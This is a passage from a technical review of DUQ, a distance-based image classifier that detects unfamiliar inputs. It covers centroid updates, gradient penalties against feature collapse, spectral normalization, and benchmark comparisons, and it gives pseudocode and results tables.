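A moving-average update is close to gradient descent. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* that if the counts stay fixed at 1, the update equals a gradient step on the squared distance with a learning rate of (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 for a momentum of 0.99. The running counts mainly adjust the rate for each stored vector, raising it when a batch has more of its examples than usual and lowering it when the batch has fewer.

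They also compared the two methods in a speech recognizer with a codebook in the middle. With gradient descent at the ordinary learning rate, the recognizer got 17.6% of phonemes wrong. Making the codebook's learning rate ten times as high lowered this to 13.1%, and using moving averages lowered it to 10.5%. Much of the benefit therefore came from updating the codebook faster. *Theory and Experiments on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (2018) cites an earlier observation that training is more stable with moving averages. Gradient descent is still workable, though, and *Self-Organising Neural Discrete Representation Learning à la Kohonen* (2023) notes that it is common in VQ-GANs, a later family of image generators.

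Łańcucki and colleagues argue that moving averages leave two problems unsolved. If the codebook starts badly, many of its vectors can go unused because they are never nearest to any encoder output, so they never move. The encoder's outputs may also change too fast for the codebook to follow. DUQ avoids the first problem because the labels supply every centroid with examples, but its centroids may still fail to keep up with the encoder.

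Learned centroids in DUQ would at first move almost as fast as the moving averages. Van Amersfoort's code averages the loss over 128 images and ten classes and uses a learning rate of 0.05 with an optimizer momentum of 0.9. With 512 entries and σ = 0.1, the pull toward its class average alone would then move a learned centroid about 0.098% of the way there per step, compared with 0.1% for the moving average. Unlike the moving average, though, the learned centroid would slow down whenever the learning rate fell, move four times as fast if the length scale were halved, and shift in response to examples of other classes.

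Van Amersfoort and colleagues say the moving averages and the new loss together stabilized training. They report no run with learned centroids, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

### Outward drift and weight decay

With this loss and these centroids alone, the centroids move farther out with every batch and never settle. Suppose cats and trucks share one output number, σ is 0.1, and all cats and their centroid are at 0.1, while all trucks and theirs are at −0.1. The cat centroid exerts no pull on the cats, but the truck centroid still pushes them outwards until the two forces balance at 0.121. The cat centroid then follows the cats, which weakens its pull and lets them move outwards again. Once the centroids are 0.4 apart, the forces balance when the cats are only 0.0001 beyond their centroid, so the drift becomes extremely slow, though it never stops.

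The same thing happens with any number of outputs. If every example is exactly at its centroid, multiplying all the matrices and centroids by a factor above 1 keeps the loss term that pulls examples toward their own centroids at zero and shrinks every term that pushes them away from other centroids, so the loss always falls.

Van den Oord and colleagues faced a related problem, in which the encoder's outputs can grow without limit if the stored vectors learn more slowly than the encoder. They added a loss term that pulls the outputs towards the stored vectors. DUQ's loss already pulls outputs towards the centroids, but this cannot stop the drift because the centroids move with the outputs.

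DUQ uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each training step. Smaller weights give smaller outputs, and the centroids follow them inwards. The outward push fades so quickly with distance that even a weak inward force balances it at some distance. The paper describes the decay as acting on the feature extractor. In the code it also acts on the matrices Wₖ, which could otherwise grow and cancel the effect.

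The published training settings for DUQ differ slightly, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between them. The paper gives a weight decay of 0.0001 for CIFAR-10, while the code's default is 0.0005. In the main text, the learning rate is multiplied by 0.2 after 25 and 50 passes through the data, but in the appendix it is divided by 10 every 25 passes.

### Choosing the length scale

Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the length scale by training networks without the gradient penalty at several values between 0 and 1, then keeping the value that gave the highest accuracy on a held-back part of the training data. The code for FashionMNIST tests 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The best value over five runs was 0.1, and a separate search on CIFAR-10 also gave 0.1.

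This search for a length scale needs no unfamiliar inputs, which is an advantage because nobody knows in advance which ones the model will encounter. But high accuracy does not guarantee good rejection, and van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that another length scale might detect unfamiliar inputs better. In their toy problem with two interleaved crescents of points, the length scale made no difference to accuracy, but the confidence looked sensible on a map of the plane only for length scales between 0.05 and 0.5.

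The length scale σ affects accuracy in practice because the starting weights and the weight decay tend to produce outputs of a certain size, and training is harder when σ doesn't suit that size. In principle the network could compensate for any choice of σ, since doubling σ, the matrices and the centroids together leaves every kernel value unchanged.

After training, changing the length scale only amounts to moving the rejection threshold, so it affects neither the predicted class nor the AUROC.

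Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) kept the original length scale of 0.1, momentum of 0.999 and 512 entries per centroid when they compared uncertainty methods in the software library *probly*. They trained their ResNet-18 networks for 200 passes through the data instead of the original 75, so a new search might have favored a different length scale.

### Accuracy without the gradient penalty

To test whether DUQ's output layer reduces accuracy, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained the same feature extractors with that layer and with a softmax. On FashionMNIST, both averaged 92.4% accuracy over five runs. On CIFAR-10, DUQ reached 94.2% and the softmax 94.1%, a difference of ten of the 10,000 test images, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

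Van Amersfoort and colleagues present this as the first time an RBF network has matched a softmax. Habib Zadeh and colleagues had done so on MNIST two years earlier, but MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence that a distance layer can train a modern deep network to normal accuracy. Both datasets have only ten classes, and DUQ has difficulty with a hundred.

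The layer adds some computation. On the graphics card used in the DUQ paper, one pass through the training data took 27 seconds with DUQ and 21 with a softmax, and classifying new images took about 25% longer with DUQ. Part of the extra training time probably comes from updating the centroids, because the code runs each batch through the network a second time to do this.

### The training procedure

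The second run comes after the gradient step, with the network in evaluation mode. In this mode, batch norm layers rescale the features using running statistics, as they will for new images, rather than the statistics of the current batch. The centroids are therefore averages of the kind of features that the classifier will later compare them with.

The running counts start at 12 or 13, close to the average of 12.8 examples per class in a batch of 128 with ten classes. The pseudocode follows the CIFAR-10 code but omits the gradient penalty, which the full method adds to the loss before the gradient step.

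```
SETUP
  sigma = 0.1        # length scale
  gamma = 0.999      # momentum of the centroids
  start the extractor and the matrices W[k] with random weights
  for each class k:
      N[k] = 13
      S[k] = 13 * (small random vector)

TRAINING, for each batch of 128 labeled images
  # Step 1: train the network while the centroids stay fixed
  for each class k:
      c[k] = S[k] / N[k]
  for each image x with label y:
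      f = extractor(x)
      for each class k:
          q[k] = mean of the squared entries of (W[k] f - c[k])
          K[k] = exp(-q[k] / (2 * sigma^2))
      loss(x) = -log K[y] - sum over k != y of log(1 - K[k])
  average the loss over the images and divide by the number of classes
  take one gradient step, with weight decay, on the extractor and all W[k]

  # Step 2: update the centroids while the network stays fixed
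  switch the network to evaluation mode
  for each class k:
      B     = number of images in the batch with label k
      total = sum of W[k] extractor(x) over those images
      N[k]  = gamma * N[k] + (1 - gamma) * B
      S[k]  = gamma * S[k] + (1 - gamma) * total
  switch the network back to training mode

CLASSIFYING a new image x with rejection threshold theta
  compute K[k] for every class, with c[k] = S[k] / N[k]
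  best = the class with the largest K[k]
  if K[best] >= theta: answer best
  otherwise:           answer "unknown"
```

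## The two-sided gradient penalty against feature collapse

DUQ's loss pulls the features of all cat images towards one centroid, but it doesn't control where the extractor places images from an unfamiliar class, such as dogs. The full method therefore adds a penalty on how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input. In models trained on CIFAR-10, this clearly improved the rejection of house-number images. It is less clear why the penalty helped, since a network can satisfy it and still ignore most changes in an image.

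### Why training discards part of the input

In van Amersfoort and colleagues' example of the input (1, 1000), the label depends only on the sign of the first number, x₁, and the training values of x₁ and x₂ come from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the extractor computes the single feature x₁ + a·x₂ and the classifier uses its sign. The classifier is then wrong on 14.8% of training inputs when a = 0.5 and on 3.2% when a = 0.1. Training therefore drives a to zero, which gives (1, 1000) the same feature as the ordinary input (1, 0). With a = 0.1, the feature of (1, 1000) would have been 101, and a distance layer would easily reject it.

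A network with more features could store x₂ separately without making more errors, but a distance loss discourages this too. A feature equal to a·x₂ adds a² on average to the squared distance between an example and its centroid, so training to reduce that distance shrinks a.

Forcing a network to represent input changes that have nothing to do with the label can lower its accuracy. If designers know that a change is irrelevant, they can build that knowledge into the network, as they do for image shifts by using convolutional layers.

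### Lipschitz and bi-Lipschitz bounds

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L₂ if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L₂. It is bi-Lipschitz if it also never shrinks a distance below L₁ times its original size, for some L₁ above zero:

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The upper bound makes the function smooth, which helps a classifier generalize. The upper bound alone does not prevent collapse, since a constant function satisfies it. The lower bound makes the function sensitive, so different inputs get different features. With L₁ = 0.1, the features of (1, 0) and (1, 1000) would be at least 100 apart.

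A lower bound gives less protection against a dog that resembles a cat. Suppose L₁ is 0.1, two cat photographs are 20 units apart in pixel values, and the dog photograph is 15 units from the nearest cat photograph. The bound keeps the two cats at least 2 units apart in feature space and the dog at least 1.5 units from that nearest cat. The dog's features can still be closer to the centroid than the cats' features are.

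No lower bound can hold for every possible image, either. DUQ's extractor maps the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, and a continuous function from more dimensions to fewer must map some different inputs to the same point. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) avoids this problem by stating the bound only for a distance between realistic inputs.

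### The penalties and where they come from

The gradient of the output with respect to the input, written ∇ₓ, contains one rate of change per pixel. Its length is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the image changes slightly. The one-sided penalty is

λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σₖ Kₖ‖² − 1),

and the two-sided penalty is

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σₖ Kₖ‖² − 1)²,

where λ sets the weight and Σₖ Kₖ is the sum of the kernel values over all classes. With λ = 1, gradients of length 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 cost 1, 0.56, 0 and 9 under the two-sided penalty. Under the one-sided penalty they cost 0, 0, 0 and 3, so an output that ignores its input costs nothing.

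Drucker and Le Cun introduced gradient penalties in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation", pushing the gradient towards zero to improve generalization. In 2017 Gulrajani and colleagues used a two-sided penalty with a target of 1 for Wasserstein GANs, which are image generators trained against a second network that has to be Lipschitz. A one-sided penalty would have met that requirement, but the two-sided one worked better in practice. Later analyses of these GANs favored the one-sided version, so the case for using a two-sided penalty in DUQ depends on DUQ's own experiments.

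The penalty uses the gradient of the sum of the kernel values. This sum is a single number, so its gradient needs no estimate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried penalizing the gradient of the features, and of each kernel value separately. Computing all the gradients of a vector takes a lot of computation, so they estimated the gradients' overall size from random combinations of the vector's entries. This worked on the two crescents of points, though not consistently, and the results on larger datasets were unsatisfactory.

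### The flat top of the kernel

For an example near its own centroid and far from the others, the sum is practically equal to the kernel value K of its class. Let r be the square root of the mean squared difference between the output vector h and the centroid. The length of the gradient of K with respect to h is then

K · r / (√n · σ²).

This length is zero at r = 0, because the kernel is flat at its peak. An example exactly on its centroid therefore incurs the full penalty λ, however sensitive the extractor is. The length is greatest at r = σ, where it is 0.27 with DUQ's CIFAR-10 settings of n = 512 and σ = 0.1.

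To get the gradient with respect to the image, we multiply by the extractor's steepness s, the fastest rate at which a small change in the image can move h along the line through the centroid. The table shows how steep the extractor must be for the gradient to reach its target length of 1.

| Kernel value | Typical difference per entry, r | Steepness needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.100 | 3.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.046 | 5.5 |
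| 0.99 | 0.014 | 16 |
| 0.999 | 0.0045 | 51 |

The penalty keeps training examples slightly away from their centroids and makes the extractor steeper around those examples. In the trained CIFAR-10 network, most test images had kernel values very close to 1, so their gradients could be near the target only if the extractor was steep. If the steepness stayed at 16 throughout, changing an image by a distance of 0.5 in the direction that moves its features directly away from the centroid could lower the kernel value from 0.99 to about 0.001.

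### Collapse in the other directions

A small change perpendicular to the gradient leaves the output almost unchanged, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that their argument is speculative for this reason, and that a network could apparently still collapse its features. In the example with two numbers, the output could rise and fall with a slope of 1 as x₁ changes and ignore x₂. The penalty would then be zero except at the turning points, yet (1, 1000) would still give the same output as (1, 0). A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, and the penalty controls the slope along only one of them.

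Summing the kernel values can also hide sensitivity. If two classes share a matrix, one kernel value rises as fast as the other falls halfway between their centroids, so the gradient of the sum is zero there.

The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies any bound, because a term in the loss only encourages one, as Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) point out in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*.

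Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried an extractor that cannot collapse, because the input can be recovered from its features. It worked well on the crescents, but on images they could not get good accuracy or uncertainty estimates from such networks, which also need a lot of memory because they never reduce the number of dimensions. They concluded that reducing dimensions is an important part of why DUQ works. If so, a good extractor has to discard some information, and the difficulty is choosing which.

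### What the penalty changed in experiments

On the two crescents, DUQ without a penalty was confident even far from the data. The one-sided penalty did not improve this, and regions of high confidence still extended beyond the crescents. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was confident on the crescents and uncertain elsewhere, including in the gap between them.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained five networks on FashionMNIST at each of seven penalty weights. The unfamiliar images were MNIST digits and NotMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts.

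| Weight λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The best weight raised the AUROC for MNIST by only 0.007, which is as large as the standard deviation between runs at that weight. Weights of 0.5 and 1 lowered it by 0.016 and 0.014. These results are better evidence that a strong penalty hurts on this pair than that a weak one helps.

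On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927, a gain of about twice the larger of the two standard deviations. Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network, which reached 0.906. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that training on CIFAR-10 encourages collapse more strongly because the images within a class vary so much. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, which is about 100 more errors on the 10,000 test images.

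They report results with the one-sided penalty only for the crescents, so we can't tell how much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from the added sensitivity. Some of it could come from a smoother output.

### Training cost and the choice of weight

The penalty nearly quadruples the training time. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 103 seconds with it and 27 without, so the full 75 passes would take a little over two hours instead of 34 minutes. Training is slower because the penalty adds a gradient to the loss, and that gradient has to be differentiated again with respect to every weight. Classifying a new image takes no longer, because the penalty applies only during training.

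The penalty tends to lower accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ, and λ shouldn't be tuned on the unfamiliar images used for the final test. For FashionMNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ using NotMNIST and ran the final test on MNIST. The value that scored best on NotMNIST also scored best on MNIST, but λ = 0.5 matched its NotMNIST score to three decimals and had the lowest MNIST score in the table.

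For CIFAR-10, they chose the penalty weight without using unfamiliar images. They picked the weight at which the kernel value best separated correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones, and this weight also gave strong detection of unfamiliar images. This method is more practical, but it assumes that a score good at detecting errors is also good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

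### Stronger penalties and worse error ranking

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether a stronger penalty makes DUQ's confidence more useful. They trained small networks on MNIST with different penalty weights, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees in steps of 20. For each network, they measured how well its confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. This score's correlation with the penalty weight was −0.83, so stronger penalties tended to go with worse rankings.

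These networks had three plain layers of 100 units, so the result may not carry over to a ResNet on photographs. Ranking errors on rotated digits is also a different task from rejecting new classes. But when Postels and colleagues tested detection of inputs from other datasets, they found no clear effect of the penalty's strength either. They suspect the cause is the straight-line distance between pixel values, which does not meaningfully measure how different two images are.

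Choosing the penalty weight by validation loss gave a best value of zero on both CIFAR-10 and the digits, which is unsurprising because the penalty lowers accuracy. DUQ networks tuned this way therefore have no protection against feature collapse beyond the output layer itself.

Other components of the network can also interfere with the penalty. *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (2021) tested the penalty in an RBF network on clusters of points. The penalty reduced feature collapse somewhat, but combining it with batch norm gave more unfamiliar points high confidence, probably because batch norm makes the output for one example depend on the rest of its batch during training. Mukhoti and colleagues write that the penalty also causes difficulties in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. DUQ's ResNet-18 has both batch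 norm and residual connections.

### Spectral normalization as a cheaper substitute

Mukhoti and colleagues instead use spectral normalization, which they describe as much faster and more stable to train. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that scales one direction by 4 and another by 0.5 would scale them by 1 and 0.125 after normalization. This limits stretching but does not prevent shrinking, so the lower bound has to come from the residual connections.

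A residual block computes x + g(x). If g is Lipschitz with a constant L below 1, the two terms cannot cancel, and the block scales distances by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. With L = 0.5, eight such blocks together keep the factor between 0.004 and 26. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, but the lower bound does not hold for the ones that reduce the size of the image.

Users often relax the limit. Postels and colleagues searched for the best value and chose 6 or 7 for each matrix instead of 1. L can then exceed 1, and the lower bound disappears. A limit of 6 therefore does not guarantee the approximate distance preservation that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* attributes to features trained with spectral normalization.

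Spectral normalization takes less training time than the gradient penalty. On the same ResNet-50, Postels and colleagues measured a training time per image of 1.14 milliseconds for a softmax network, 2.26 for Mukhoti and colleagues' method, which uses spectral normalization, and 3.68 for DUQ, which uses the gradient penalty. The 2026 software library by Hofman and colleagues keeps these regularizers for both methods. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) also uses spectral normalization with residual connections to prevent feature collapse.

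### Whether such bounds prevent collapse

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi replaced DUQ's penalty with a network whose two bounds the user sets in advance. On FashionMNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 against MNIST and from 0.900 to 0.964 against NotMNIST, and accuracy rose by one percentage point. However, they set the upper bound to 3 and the lower bound to zero, so the improvement cannot come from a guarantee against collapse. For CIFAR-10, they placed a bounded network in front of an ordinary DUQ network. This raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.83 to 0.89, but the DUQ network could still collapse its features.

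In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested spectral normalization and residual connections with two other distance-aware output layers. Together they reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on images of tissue samples. Accuracy on altered versions of the familiar images fell. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that a network forced to keep irrelevant features, such as the color of a digit, may come to rely on them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had warned of this drawback of sensitivity.

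Jimenez and Katzfuss studied where in a network features collapse. For each layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they computed the share of total variance that was within classes, and called the layer collapsed if this share was below 0.2. Spectral normalization delayed collapse until the last layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some intermediate layers already separated the classes well and had not yet collapsed. This suggests using features from one of those layers instead of changing the training.

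One test of this used handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, with FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar set. A ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.99 with spectral normalization, without it, and with features from an intermediate layer, which left little room for the bound to show a benefit. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, improved from 0.93 to 1.00 with intermediate features. The two datasets are easy to tell apart, and variance within the known classes is only an indirect measure of what happens to unfamiliar inputs.

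Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, measured uncertainty directly instead of testing the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They used 13 tables of real data but generated the target values, so that they could compute the correct uncertainty for each input. Of the 17 methods, the two that came closest were the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, which combines spectral normalization with an output layer whose uncertainty grows away from the training data, and a similar probabilistic model applied directly to the inputs, which has no learned features that could collapse. This fits the idea that preserving distances helps, at least for tables of numbers, where straight-line distance is more meaningful than for pixels. But the ranking does not separate the effect of spectral normalization from that of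 the output layer.

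## How well DUQ detects unfamiliar inputs and its own errors

In 2020, DUQ detected unfamiliar images about as well as five separately trained softmax networks and classified images about four times as fast. Later comparisons have been less favorable. In a benchmark from November 2026, an ordinary softmax network did at least as well as DUQ at detecting unfamiliar images and at avoiding its own errors. DUQ's kernel value is better suited to detecting unfamiliar images than to avoiding errors.

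### The 2020 comparisons

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUQ mainly with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. When the networks predict different classes, the average spreads over several classes and its entropy rises. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and it serves as the rejection score. Each network had the same feature extractor as DUQ, with a softmax layer on top. The researchers trained on FashionMNIST and used MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images, then trained on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC for each pair.

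| Method | FashionMNIST, digits | CIFAR-10, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | – |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 |

The last two rows come from earlier work with other networks. The likelihood ratio method uses a generative model, which learns how probable an image is instead of which class it belongs to. The method then corrects for the probability of the background. Such a model takes more computation to train than DUQ and can't be used to judge whether a classifier's answer on a familiar image is reliable. The Mahalanobis method needed unfamiliar images for tuning.

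Van Amersfoort and colleagues used batch norm statistics from the training set when they tested DUQ, because unfamiliar inputs rarely arrive in whole batches. Rescaling test images by the statistics of their own batch would have made the task too easy, since a batch made up entirely of digits stands out as a group even when the individual digits would not.

On FashionMNIST, DUQ clearly beat the ensemble with or without its gradient penalty. On CIFAR-10, it needed the penalty to beat even a single softmax network. The difference between DUQ and an ensemble of five there was smaller than the variation between runs. DUQ performed about as well as an ensemble of three, which scored 0.926, while an ensemble of fifteen scored 0.942.

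Ensembles may do better on CIFAR-10 because their networks can differ more on complicated images. On the two crescents of points, every network in the ensemble separated the classes with nearly the same diagonal line, so the ensemble was uncertain only along that line and confident everywhere else, even far from the data.

### Accuracy after rejection, and the cost

AUROC does not measure whether the classifier names the right class for the familiar images it accepts. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which they considered closer to actual use. They mixed the familiar and unfamiliar test images, rejected a growing share of them, starting with those the model was least confident about, and measured accuracy on the rest. Any answer on an unfamiliar image counted as an error.

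The mix for CIFAR-10 had 10,000 familiar images and about 26,000 images of house numbers. Without rejection, even a perfect classifier would be only 28% accurate, and to reach 100% it would have to reject the 72% of images that are house numbers. DUQ and the ensemble of five had very similar curves. On the FashionMNIST mix, DUQ did better than the ensemble, although the ensemble was 1.2 percentage points more accurate on the clothing images.

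This test still mostly measures how well DUQ detects unfamiliar images. DUQ was 93.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, so it made about 680 errors on familiar images, which is fewer than 3% of the errors in the mix before any rejection. A classifier in use would probably receive far fewer unfamiliar inputs, so its errors on familiar ones would matter much more.

DUQ's practical advantage over an ensemble is that it needs less time and memory after training. It classified images only slightly more slowly than a single softmax network, while an ensemble of five takes five times as long and needs five times the memory. On a larger network, ResNet-50, Postels and colleagues measured 0.35 milliseconds per image for DUQ and 0.36 for a softmax, so the overhead can be negligible. But DUQ saved almost no time in training, since one pass through CIFAR-10 with the gradient penalty took almost as long as the 105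 seconds the whole ensemble needed.

### Ranking errors on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues tested whether classifiers are less confident when they are wrong. They used CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five strengths. The corruptions don't change an image's correct label, so each answer can still be marked right or wrong. The AUROC in this test is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

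They also used a measure that gives more weight to confident errors. They sorted the answers from most to least confident and computed the accuracy of the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. They then averaged these accuracies and rescaled the average so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1.

Suppose classifiers A and B each give three right and three wrong answers. Ranked from most to least confident, A's answers are wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, and B's are right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right. Both have an AUROC of 0.67, but the second measure is 0.01 for A and 0.58 for B. A is worse for anyone who acts only on the most confident answers.

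The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. SNGP stands for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues' method, fits a Gaussian density to the features of each class.

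| Method | Accuracy, clean images | AUROC, own errors | Second measure, own errors | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | – | – |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
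| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.937 | 0.758 |

DUQ was slightly worse than a plain softmax at detecting its own errors as measured by AUROC, and much worse by the second measure. This suggests that more of DUQ's errors were among its most confident answers. The ensemble was far better by both measures.

These DUQ networks were seven percentage points less accurate than the 2020 networks, and choosing the penalty weight by validation loss had left them without a penalty. Their AUROC of 0.843 on house numbers is close to the 0.861 that van Amersfoort and colleagues reported for DUQ without a penalty. The table therefore provides little evidence of how well DUQ with a penalty would rank its errors.

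### Why distance can say little about correctness

Suppose the length scale is 1, the cat centroid is at (0, 0), the truck centroid is at (2, 0), and both classes use the same matrix. Inputs at (−0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0) are equally far from the cat centroid, so DUQ classifies both as cats with a confidence of 0.67. The first has a truck kernel value of only 0.01, but the second has one of 0.55 and could easily be a truck. A softmax over minus half the squared distances would give "cat" shares of 0.98 and 0.55. The gap between the best two classes helps predict errors, but DUQ's confidence is only the largest kernel value and doesn't include that gap.

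Conversely, DUQ's confidence can fall while its answers stay right. For example, fog might move the features of every cat picture away from the cat centroid without bringing them closer to any other centroid. The drop in confidence would help people notice a problem with the camera, but it would make confidence a worse guide to errors.

Postels and colleagues make a similar argument about methods that score an input by its place in feature space. Features contain information about whether an answer is right, but also other information that affects distances and densities. These methods also rely on a single set of weights, whereas an ensemble shows where other networks that fit the training data would answer differently, which is often where errors occur.

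A study of fetal ultrasound images also found that better detection of unfamiliar inputs did not mean better detection of errors. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained ResNet-50 networks with eight uncertainty methods, including DUQ. Some networks learned to identify the body part in the image and others the scanner. For almost every method, the scanner networks were better at detecting images from other hospitals, some of which had less advanced equipment. But their uncertainty was generally a worse guide to when the body-part classifier should decline to answer, perhaps because an image from an unfamiliar scanner can still be easy to classify.

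### What a kernel value means for the threshold

DUQ's training loss treats ambiguous inputs in a specific way. Suppose an image is so blurred that half of all such images are cats and half are trucks. The average loss for the cat class is then

−½ log K − ½ log(1 − K),

which is lowest at K = 0.5. The same holds for the truck class, so ideal training gives both classes a kernel value of 0.5. An unfamiliar image can also score 0.5 simply because its features lie a little over one length scale from a centroid.

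No threshold on the largest kernel value can separate these two images. A threshold of 0.6 rejects the blurred image, and one of 0.4 accepts it but also accepts every unfamiliar image that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. In the 2020 experiment, the kernel values of the house numbers were spread evenly over the whole range, so lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 would accept about another fifth of them. A high threshold would reject few CIFAR-10 images, because most scored very close to 1, but it would reject many inputs from a dataset with many ambiguous ones.

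A kernel value is not a reliable estimate of the probability of its class. The loss pushes it toward that probability on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that it gets there, and unfamiliar inputs have no correct class. The value also depends on an arbitrary length scale. Doubling this scale after training replaces every kernel value K with its fourth root, so a confidence of 0.61 becomes 0.88 although the predicted class stays the same. Van Amersfoort and colleagues left a version with calibrated probabilities to future work.

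A threshold of 0.98 on the kernel value doesn't mean that at least 98% of the accepted answers are right, so Chow's rule, which derives the threshold from how harmful an error would be, cannot use kernel values directly. One can instead choose the threshold from the kernel values of held-out familiar inputs. With 1,000 such inputs, a threshold at the 50th-lowest value accepts about 95% of them.

Even then, the meaning of a rejection depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose this threshold accepts 30% of them. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, they make up only 0.3% of the accepted inputs and 12% of the rejected ones, so most rejected inputs are familiar ones with low scores. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, they make up 24% of the accepted inputs. One can also use held-out data to estimate how often the classifier is right at each kernel value, but that estimate fails when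 the mix of inputs changes.

### Small training sets

A classifier trained on very few examples should give uncertain predictions. *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tested this by training small convolutional networks on between 1 and 5,000 images per class from FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. It used six uncertainty methods and a baseline without any, and repeated the training five times for each training set size.

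DUQ was the least confident method when trained on few examples, although its accuracy was similar to that of the others. Valdenegro-Toro takes this as a sign that its confidence reflects its lack of knowledge. The evidence is mixed, however, because DUQ's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was unstable at some training set sizes. For example, a group of answers with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80% has a gap of 0.2. The length scale can raise or lower all kernel values together, so low confidence and a large gap may partly reflect the value chosen for it.

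Comparisons of confidence on different sets of images avoid this problem. With few training examples, most methods easily distinguished their training images from unfamiliar ones, but they got worse at this as the training set grew. DUQ got better, possibly because with few examples it was unsure even about its training images. Every method got better at distinguishing familiar test images from unfamiliar ones as the training set grew, which matters more in use.

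This study used a slightly modified DUQ. Valdenegro-Toro trained the centroids by gradient descent because they did not converge with so few examples when updated by moving average.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most thorough recent test of DUQ is the benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026 with their software library *probly*. They compared 27 methods and baselines, training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 three times per method. For DUQ, they used the original penalty weight of 0.5. The table shows some of the methods compared.

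The first column is the area under the accuracy-reject curve on familiar images, which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. The other two give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, one for CIFAR-100, which is similar to the familiar images, and one averaged over dissimilar sets of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble, but keeps the lowest and highest probabilities they give each class instead of only the average.

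| Method | Accuracy-reject area | Similar images | Dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| DUQ | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
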